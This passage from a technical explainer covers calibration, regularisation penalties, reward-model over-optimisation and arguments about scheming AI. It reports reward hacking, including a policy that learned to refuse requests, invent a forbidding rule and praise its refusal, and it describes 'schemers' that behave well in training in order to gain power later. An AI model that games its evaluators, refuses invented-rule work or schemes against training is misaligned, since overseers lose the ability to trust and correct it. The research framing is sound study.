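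1. *A violation allows a correction.* Replace f with f + βc, and move any prediction outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end of it. Before this last change, the new expected squared loss is the old loss − 2β² + β² × (average of c²). Since c² is at most 1, the loss falls by at least β². Moving predictions back into the range can only lower it further.
2. *The correction has a fixed size.* The corrected model needs n nodes to compute f, k nodes to compute c, and 2 nodes to limit the range, so n + k + 2 in total.
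3. *The best larger network limits the violation.* If f has the lowest loss of any n-node network, β² is at most the amount by which k + 2 extra nodes can lower the best loss. If that amount is at most α, then |β| is at most √α.
4. *Large improvements are rare.* The best squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size. Starting from any size and repeatedly adding k + 2 nodes, one can therefore find at most 1/α steps that each lower it by more than α. There are k + 2 such sequences of sizes, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are exceptions.

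For auditors with 98 nodes and α = 0.01, all but at most 10,000 network sizes guarantee that every loss-minimising network has a multicalibration error of no more than 0.1. A size chosen at random from the first ten million has at most a 0.1% chance of being an exception.

The theorem relies on a slightly larger network being able to contain both the original model and its correction, a property that logistic regression lacks. It does not assume that any network comes close to the true probabilities.

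The exceptions may be unavoidable with this method of proof. Błasiok and colleagues study a simpler class of models that each use only a limited number of inputs, and a weaker requirement in which auditors do not see the prediction. If the outcome is the majority vote of many random yes-or-no inputs, a model that omits some of them leaves an error that an auditor can detect from the omitted inputs alone. The number of exceptional sizes in this class matches the upper limit, apart from a constant factor.

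### A penalty that removes the exceptions

At an exceptional size, the correction would lower the loss substantially but does not fit into the network. A penalty on size solves this by allowing a network of any size and adding a fixed amount to the training objective for each node.

Take 98-node auditors and α = 0.01 again, and minimise

expected squared loss + 0.0001 × number of nodes.

Correcting a violation adds 100 nodes, which raises the penalty by 0.01. If the violation exceeded 0.1, the correction would lower the loss by more than 0.01, and the corrected network would have a lower penalised loss than the optimum, which is impossible. The penalised optimum therefore has a multicalibration error of at most 0.1.

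The optimum also has at most about 2,500 nodes. A single node can output the average outcome, with a loss of at most 0.25, and a network with more than about 2,500 nodes would have a penalty greater than the single node's loss and penalty combined. If training finds a network whose penalised loss is within 0.001 of the minimum, the guarantee weakens only slightly, to √0.011, or about 0.105.

An error of 0.1 is a weak guarantee for small groups. By the definition above, it allows an average error of 0.2 in a group that makes up half the population, and it doesn't limit the average error at all in a group that makes up 10%. A slightly different correction gives a better limit. If a model underestimates a group with share p by e on average, raising all its predictions in that group by e lowers the loss by at least p × e². This correction also adds 0.01 to the penalty if a 98-node network can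 identify the group, so e is at most √(0.01/p), which is 0.14 for half the population and 0.32 for a tenth of it. A smaller penalty per node tightens these limits but allows larger networks.

### Comparing the gain with the cost

The same reasoning applies to properties other than calibration. Suppose an ideal model has some property and a trained model violates it. If one can repair the violation, compare how much the repair lowers the loss with how much it raises the penalty. At a penalised optimum,

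gain in loss ≤ λ × rise in penalty,

because otherwise the repaired model would be better. A property carries over, at least approximately, when every large violation has a repair that gains more than it costs.

Three things can prevent this:

- The model class may not contain the repaired model, as in the logistic regression example.
- The repair may be too expensive. A penalty of 0.01 per node would make the 100-node correction cost 1, more than any correction could gain.
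- The violation may not raise the loss at all. With two identical colour sensors, for example, the loss does not depend on how a model divides its weight between them, so this test cannot show that it will rely on both equally.

The cost matters only when the penalty is traded off against the loss, not when it merely breaks ties.

#### Residuals in penalised logistic regression

With a squared weight penalty, one can calculate the remaining violation exactly. Suppose logistic regression minimises average logarithmic loss + (λ/2) × the sum of the squared weights, leaving the constant out of the penalty. The *residual* of an example is its outcome minus the predicted probability. Raising the weight of feature j by a small amount h lowers the loss by about h × the average of (residual × feature j), and raises the penalty by about h × λ × weight j. At the optimum these are equal, so

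average of (residual × feature j) = λ × weight j.

With λ = 0.01 and a weight of 3, the model's underestimate multiplied by the feature averages 0.03 over all examples. If the feature is 1 for half the examples and 0 for the rest, the model underestimates that half by an average of 6 percentage points. If the feature is 1 for only a tenth of the examples, it underestimates that tenth by an average of 30 points. The penalty makes the model less accurate for small groups, even when their outcomes differ sharply from everyone else's.

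This violation disappears as λ goes to zero. A model whose weights are all zero has a loss of at most ln 2, so no weight in the trained model can exceed √(2 ln 2/λ) in size. The average above is therefore at most 1.18√λ, or 0.118 when λ = 0.01. With a lasso penalty of λ|w|, the average is at most λ for every feature, however large the weight.

If there is no penalty and an optimum exists, the average is exactly zero for every feature. This does not make the model calibrated. The best logistic model in the counterexample also has an average of zero, yet its predictions are far from the observed frequencies. Only a narrower property carries over, namely that the errors are uncorrelated with each feature.

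### What the theorems leave open

The multicalibration theorem applies to a network that minimises the population loss, or nearly does, but does not show whether gradient descent finds one. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that neural network training automatically produces fairness. They suggest, as a conjecture, that gradient descent might not miss easy improvements.

The loss must also be the population loss. A network that fits every training label exactly cannot lower its *training* loss by adjusting its outputs, but it may be badly overconfident on new data, as can happen with logistic regression without early stopping. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference between training and population loss to explain why older image classifiers, trained to fit small datasets exactly, were often miscalibrated. The problem is smaller for models that make a single pass over a very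 large dataset.

The theorems also do not cover weight decay in deep networks. A size penalty grows by a known amount with each correction, but a weight penalty grows by an amount that depends on how large the correction's weights must be. Błasiok and colleagues do not bound that amount. When a network has normalisation layers or is trained with AdamW, a squared penalty may not even describe what weight decay does.

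Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, tested whether ordinary training is enough. They trained linear models on tables, and neural networks on images and text. Then they fitted small decision trees that adjusted each model's predictions using the prediction itself and the person's group memberships. The table shows the calibration error in the worst group:

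| Task | Ordinary training | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (images) | 0.291 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 (table) | 0.282 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments (text) | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Age (images) | 0.111 | 0.021 |

Ordinary training therefore left substantial, correctable errors in these tasks. But on a task of predicting travel times, the multicalibration error was already low before the adjustment.

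The guarantee for the adjusted models again depends on local optimality. If a second round of the same adjustment would lower the squared loss by at most ε, the multicalibration error is at most √ε plus an allowance for rounding the predictions. In all six tasks that Jin and colleagues tested, a second round lowered the measured loss by at most 0.0001. Their method needs extra data for the adjustment, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) points out that this is worthwhile only if using the same data to train the original model would help less.

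### Why calibrated language models make errors

Pre-training minimises a proper loss, the logarithmic loss on the next token, so one might expect a pre-trained language model to be calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses local optimality to argue that such a model will also produce false statements, even if its training text contains none.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to valid texts and to N plausible but false ones. Call a text "likely" if its probability is above 1/N, and let δ be the difference between how often likely texts occur in the model's output and in the training data. If we multiply the probabilities of all likely texts by a factor s and rescale all probabilities to sum to 1, the loss changes at a rate of δ at s = 1, ignoring the sign. If δ is not zero, a small change in s therefore lowers the loss. So if no small change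 in s lowers the loss appreciably, δ is near zero. With a penalty of weight λ, δ can be nonzero at the optimum. Its size then equals λ times the rate at which the penalty changes with s, again ignoring the sign, provided the model class allows the rescaling.

Kalai and colleagues then compare generating text with classifying it. Take a mixture of half training texts and half false texts drawn at random, and classify each text as valid if it is likely. If this classifier is wrong with probability m, the model's own error rate is at least

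2m − V/N − δ.

The proof bounds two shares that, by definition, add up to 2m: the share of training texts that are not likely and the share of false texts that are likely. Each likely false text has a probability above 1/N, so the second share is at most the probability that the model generates a likely false text. The first share is at most δ plus the probability that the model generates a text that is not likely. Such a text is either false or one of at most V valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/N. Adding the two bounds gives 2m ≤ error rate + V/N + δ.

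Birthdays illustrate the result. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, and nobody can infer the right date from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but that answer would then appear more often in its output than in the training text, which would raise the loss.

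Calibration here means matching the training text, and the theorem shows that a calibrated model can still state falsehoods. A system that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors, so not every model must make them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that post-training (the further training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant) can reduce false statements while making the model less calibrated.

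### Calibration before post-training

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether language models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers as well as about single tokens. They asked each model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematical problems and two of factual questions.

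Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with local optimality. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, it could lower its loss by making its most likely answer less probable. But it writes one token at a time, so it can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

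If the explanation is right, calibration should fail when models reason step by step, because they usually can't predict their answer before they have done the reasoning. Pre-trained models did become miscalibrated on mathematical problems when they reasoned first, and they were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one.

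As a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. The models for which this was easy were also better calibrated, so calibration held where the repair was easy to learn. This is evidence for the mechanism, but it is still an assumption that training has learned the repair when it is easy to learn.

Early stopping may also help calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out data and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often care only about accuracy and keep training even as the held-out loss gets worse.

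A model can give calibrated answers and still be miscalibrated in other ways. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the unpredictability of a model's own text with its logarithmic loss on human text, two quantities that should be equal. The models' text became too unpredictable as it got longer, and this error accumulated at a similar rate in models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers also prove that correcting the error need not raise the loss if one can predict how unpredictable the rest of a text will be. This correction is harder than adjusting the probability of a short answer.

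### Calibration after post-training

Post-training often rewards answers that people prefer or that a program marks as correct. Neither reward is a proper loss, so the argument for calibration no longer applies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pre-trained version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained to minimise logarithmic loss, and both were better calibrated than a third version trained further on preferences between answers.

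Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six open-weight models. They used multiple-choice questions and the probabilities that each model gave to the four options. Each model's post-trained version answered the questions both as plain text and in the chat format that assistants normally use:

| Model | Accuracy, pre-trained | Accuracy, post-trained (chat) | Calibration error, pre-trained | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat |
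|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made all six models more accurate but less calibrated. Their squared loss on the four options also rose, so their probabilities became worse overall even though their top answers improved. Most of the damage was present without the chat format, and adding the format made it somewhat worse. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

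Part of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own rather than the user's, the model's confidence in it rose by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the confidence measure. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore improved calibration without retraining.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scored no better than a wrong guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM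 Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that standard training will keep harming calibration until developers measure it.

#### Putting a proper loss back into the reward

Another remedy is to make the model state its confidence c and to reward it with

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this reward, which an earlier method called RLCR introduced. If an answer is correct with probability q, the expected reward is q² − (c − q)². The best stated confidence is therefore c = q, and the reward is then q², which still favours more accurate answers. The ideal optimum is calibrated again.

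The optimiser can still undo this. Many developers use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each question and divides the differences between their rewards by the standard deviation of those rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines the effect of this division when a model predicts random outcomes.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, all the sampled forecasts v are close together, and the reward is minus the squared error. As a forecast increases, its reward rises at a rate of 2(1 − v) if the event happens and falls at a rate of 2v if it does not. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these rates balance at v = 0.7. Dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation removes the factors 2(1 − v) and 2v, because the standard deviation is proportional to them. The upward push then has a weight of 0.7 and the downward push a weight of 0.3, whatever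 the forecast, so training drives the forecasts towards 1.

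## Learned rewards: whether a penalty on the policy prevents failure

Developers want language models to give answers that people find good, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) learns one from examples. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to assign scores that predict their choices. Under the usual assumption, an answer that scores one point more than another wins 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to get high scores. Since the scores are only estimates, developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model.

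A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. The *true reward* is how good an action really is, and the *learned reward* is the reward model's estimate. A policy's *return* is the reward it can expect, added up over time if the task has several steps. Its *regret* is

(best possible return − its return) / (best possible return − worst possible return),

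measured in true reward. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The standard objective, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, describe it, is

expected learned reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

The reference policy is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new policy's answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. For each prompt, the optimum gives an answer y the probability

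π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the learned reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(policy, π\*). This is largest when the policy equals π\*.

The penalised optimum is therefore the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted. With β = 0.1, if one answer scores 0.2 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that an answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. This gives little protection in practice, because language models give almost every answer at least a tiny probability.

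### Low average error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* whether an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure a reward model's error as the average gap between learned and true reward on the data distribution, divided by the range of true rewards. They call a data distribution *safe* if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below some limit L.

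Without a penalty, a failure is easy to construct. Suppose a bad policy's behaviour makes up less than ε of the data, and the reward model is exactly right about everything else but gives this behaviour the highest possible true reward. The model is then wrong on less than ε of the data, by at most the full reward range, so its average error as a fraction of that range is below ε. But the bad policy receives the maximum learned reward at every step, so it is optimal under the learned reward.

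In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers are so rare in the data that a reward model could badly overrate them with almost no effect on its average error. For an error limit of ε, no data distribution is safe if there are at least 1/ε bad policies whose behaviours don't overlap, because at least one of the behaviours must make up no more than ε of the data. If the limit is 1%, a hundred harmful styles are enough.

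A guarantee does exist if the data cover every action in every situation. It is sufficient that

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest situation and action) × L,

where γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less. Returns can vary by at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much as rewards, so everything before the rarest probability comes to at most 1/√2. If the rarest probability is one in a million and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 in 100 million, even in this most favourable case. Fluri and colleagues proved that the bound is tight to within a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. Most individual answers that a language model could give are also far rarer than one in a million.

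### What the penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues proved similar results for policies trained with a penalty. One positive result assumes that the data cover everything, that the penalty is smallest at the reference policy, and that the reference policy is not already optimal under the true reward with the same penalty. Under these assumptions, a small enough error in the learned reward guarantees that the optimal policy under the learned reward and penalty has lower regret than the reference policy.

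The failure can also occur with a penalty on the policy. Without a penalty, any bad policy can cause it if the policy's behaviour makes up less than ε of the data. With a penalty, the proof covers only the worst possible policy, and its behaviour must make up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data. The constant C depends on the task, the regret limit and the penalty. If C were 99 and ε were 1%, the behaviour would have to make up at most 0.01% of the data, compared with less than 1% without a penalty.

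The formula for π\* shows why a KL penalty offers limited protection. Suppose that normal answers have a true reward and a learned reward of 1, and that a harmful answer has a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in a million. If the reward model gives the harmful answer a score of 3 and β is 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e²⁰, and the optimal penalised policy gives it 99.8% of the time. The regret is 0.998, although the reward model's average error under the reference policy is three in a million.

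A larger β helps, but it also makes the policy learn much less from the correct scores. With β = 1, the harmful answer would need a score of about 14.8 to become as likely as all normal answers together, compared with about 2.4 with β = 0.1. Making the harmful answer rarer helps very little. If its reference probability were one in a billion and β were 0.1, a score of 3.7 would be enough for the policy to give it 99.8% of the time, and the average error would fall to about four in a billion. The error needed to overcome the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the error's effect on the average shrinks in proportion to the answer's probability.

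Fluri and colleagues proved a version of this result for RLHF, with a reward model trained on comparisons between the reference policy's answers. It applies if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, which they expect to be true of language models. The test of gain against cost that preserved calibration cannot help here, because avoiding the bad answer lowers the learned reward.

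These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low average error exists, but not how likely training is to produce one. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leave open how many real failures have this cause. The proofs also assume that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, reinforcement learning uses answers sampled from the policy, so training might never include an answer with a probability of one in a million.

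### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how the size of rare errors matters. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

Suppose a policy takes the answers with a learned reward above some threshold t and raises their total probability to 10/t. This raises its average learned reward by roughly 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this takes for two kinds of tail:

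| Threshold t | Tail probability 1/t³ (heavy) | Tail probability e^(−t) (light) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy in the last row differs from the reference policy in only about one answer in 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence this small can hardly change its average. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies therefore gain unlimited learned reward while their KL divergence goes to zero and their true reward ends up no higher than the reference policy's. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

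In this case the penalised objective has no maximum, because Z is infinite. Training can then approach different high-scoring policies, depending on the optimiser. Kwa and colleagues think the learned reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could still raise the true reward.

A weak penalty is enough for high true reward if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit. Under these conditions, the penalised optimum's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

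The independence assumption is essential, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. Suppose that true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model is exact except for mediocre answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. For these, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. But almost all the answers with very high learned rewards are mediocre ones with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores never raises the average true reward above 1.

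Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applied. On text written by a chatbot, the larger model's scores were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores were also approximately normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot but gain only about 0.02 in average reward, which is far from catastrophic Goodhart. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

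Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose capped reward would be the same for a large loss and an enormous one. Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a *Rényi divergence*, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The learned reward is then bounded at a fixed divergence for a broad family of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones.

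### Over-optimisation in experiments

*Over-optimisation* means that further training raises the learned reward but lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from these labels, and policies trained on the smaller models' scores. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. It approximately followed

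d × (a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants.

Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance. Gao and colleagues compared this to early stopping. The comparison has some theoretical support, since expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities, and for linear objectives, stopping exponentiated gradient descent early matches a KL penalty exactly. Gao and colleagues warned that the finding could be sensitive to training settings. Their experiments also used GPT-3-era models, with policies of mostly 1.2 billion parameters.

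The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* uses the formula for π\* to train the policy directly on human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues tested this and two related methods on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. As β fell and the KL divergence grew, the share of answers that a judge preferred typically rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

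#### How far the data allow a policy to move

If a policy should stay within some distance of the reference, that distance ought to depend on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

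Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true rewards, and p the probability that an answer is relevant to a prompt. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising K by only about 2.3. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by just 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They approximated the KL-penalised optimum directly, by sampling 8,192 answers to each test prompt and reweighting them with the exponential formula. The best gold score rose roughly with √(ln M), though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. This supports the rule for typical answers but is little evidence about the rare failures that Fluri and colleagues describe. A harmful answer with a probability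 of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 8,192 samples.

#### When the gold judge fails too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with newer systems. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate gpt-oss-120b, then trained policies on the judges' scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. With judges that gave a score immediately, most policies eventually received 9s, but their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

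When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising. But one of the best-scoring policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold model, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses high scores even after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The policy also won about 90% of comparisons on a public creative-writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A rising gold score therefore shows that a policy is improving only if the policy has not learned to exploit the gold model too.

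### Penalties other than KL

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. A different penalty can give a stronger guarantee, though. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the learned and true rewards have a correlation of r under the reference policy. They measure distance by the *χ² divergence*, the average of (new probability / reference probability) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. Measuring each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

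gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in learned reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1.8 standard deviations of learned reward with a χ² divergence of 4 must gain at least 0.75 standard deviations of true reward.

This suggests a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the learned reward. Under a KL penalty, the one-in-a-million harmful answer becomes as likely as all normal answers together if its score is higher by 13.8β. Under the χ² penalty, optimisation raises its probability only if its score is higher by more than 1,000λ. A single error of that size would account for all the variance in the learned reward that its correlation with the true reward leaves unexplained, so a reward model with correlation r can't contain a larger one.

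The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy achieves a positive lower bound, and r is hard to determine when the true reward is unknown. In an RLHF experiment, the median true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty. Having a penalty therefore mattered much more than which divergence it used.

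In tasks with many steps, the effect of a penalty also depends on which probabilities it compares. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, using a hand-written reward in place of a learned one. This reward put too much weight on cost. Slightly lower doses at each step kept the policy's actions close to the reference policy's but eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. Even the best KL penalty on actions gave a slightly lower true reward than the reference policy, while penalising changes in how often the policy reached each situation gave a higher one. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that answers once, but not for AI agents that act over many steps.

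#### Penalising sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't penalise distance at all. They argue that wrongly high rewards often form sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy greatly changes the reward. They therefore penalise the squared size of the gradient, which favours flatter regions. The table shows some of their results with Qwen 2.5 models. The first row gives the share of answers preferred to a reference answer, and the others give accuracy on school-level mathematics:

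| Source of the reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

With the language-model judge, training without a penalty reduced accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, as the model learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and tags. The KL penalty prevented most of this drop. Gradient penalties may also fail, since a wrongly high reward could form a broad, flat region. The theory behind them also assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens.

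Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so i rounds have the same optimum as a single run with a penalty of β/i. The method raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarisation task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no single value of β matched it. Two procedures with the same optimum can therefore produce policies of very different quality.

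### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers now omit the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for reasoning models, drops the penalty because such models have to move far from their starting point. Instead of a learned reward, it uses +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur because this reward is bounded.

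Without a penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, whatever its reasoning or style, so implicit bias determines which one training returns. A vanishing KL penalty would break the tie in favour of the reference policy restricted to correct answers.

Accuracy on hard questions can fall during training even when the reward is rule-based. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics without a penalty, and its accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions peaked at 15.2% after 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly over the same period. With the gradient penalty, accuracy on the hardest fifth reached 16.2%.

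Some developers have kept a KL penalty mainly for stability. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty preserved variety in the answers during long training runs that start from a fine-tuned model. The penalty gradually dominated the objective and slowed learning, so the developers periodically reset the reference policy.

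## Predicting what a trained AI system will be like from what scores best

Developers can observe how an AI system behaves during training, but this may not reveal what the system aims for. Some arguments about AI risk try to infer its likely aims from the training process. A common version runs as follows:

1. Training selects for a high score.
2. A system that behaves well only in order to pass training would score as well as any other, and might be simpler.
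3. Training will therefore tend to produce such a system.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this kind of system a *schemer*. It behaves well in training so that training leaves its goals alone and it can gain power later. He compares schemers with three other types. Suppose training rewards a system for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, the stretch of activity that one score covers:

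| Type | What it ultimately aims for |
|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in the episode, as intended |
| Misgeneralised system | Something that nearly always goes with getting the coins |
| Reward seeker | The reward itself, in the episode |
| Schemer | Almost anything beyond the episode |

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that schemers are the default outcome of machine learning. He assumes that training will eventually be so varied and demanding that every high-scoring system fully understands what its developers want. Saints and schemers then behave identically throughout training, so the score cannot separate them. The type that emerges depends on the *inductive bias* of training, which is the combined effect of all its regularisers, explicit or implicit.

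### Two readings of simplicity

Carlsmith points out that the claim that training favours schemers because they are simpler can mean two things. On one reading, simplicity matters only because it raises the score. A schemer's simple goal might take up fewer parameters and leave more for skills that earn reward. On the other reading, simplicity is a separate criterion. Training then favours the simpler of two systems with equal scores, and can favour a simple enough system over one that scores higher.

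The first reading concerns only the loss, and matters only if parameters are so scarce that a few more would improve the score. The second concerns a regulariser, so applying it requires knowing what the regulariser penalises and how heavily. Carlsmith finds the first more compelling. He also mentions evidence for the second, that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, but had not investigated this evidence in depth.

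### Does training find what scores best?

In an online discussion of Carlsmith's report, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to a common way of reasoning about training. People imagine an algorithm, argue in words that it would get a lower loss than another, and conclude that training will tend to find it. Turner gave two counterexamples from practice. Developers often stop training early to save computation, and a network trained to imitate a larger network's outputs (*distillation*) can reach a much lower loss than the same network trained to convergence from scratch.

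Distillation shows that a model class can contain better-scoring models that ordinary training doesn't find, so training could miss a schemer even if it had the best score of all. Early stopping is a weaker counterexample, because it can favour certain solutions in a predictable way. In least squares, for example, it exactly minimises the training loss plus a known penalty. Early stopping therefore undermines predictions based on loss alone, but not necessarily those based on loss and a regulariser together.

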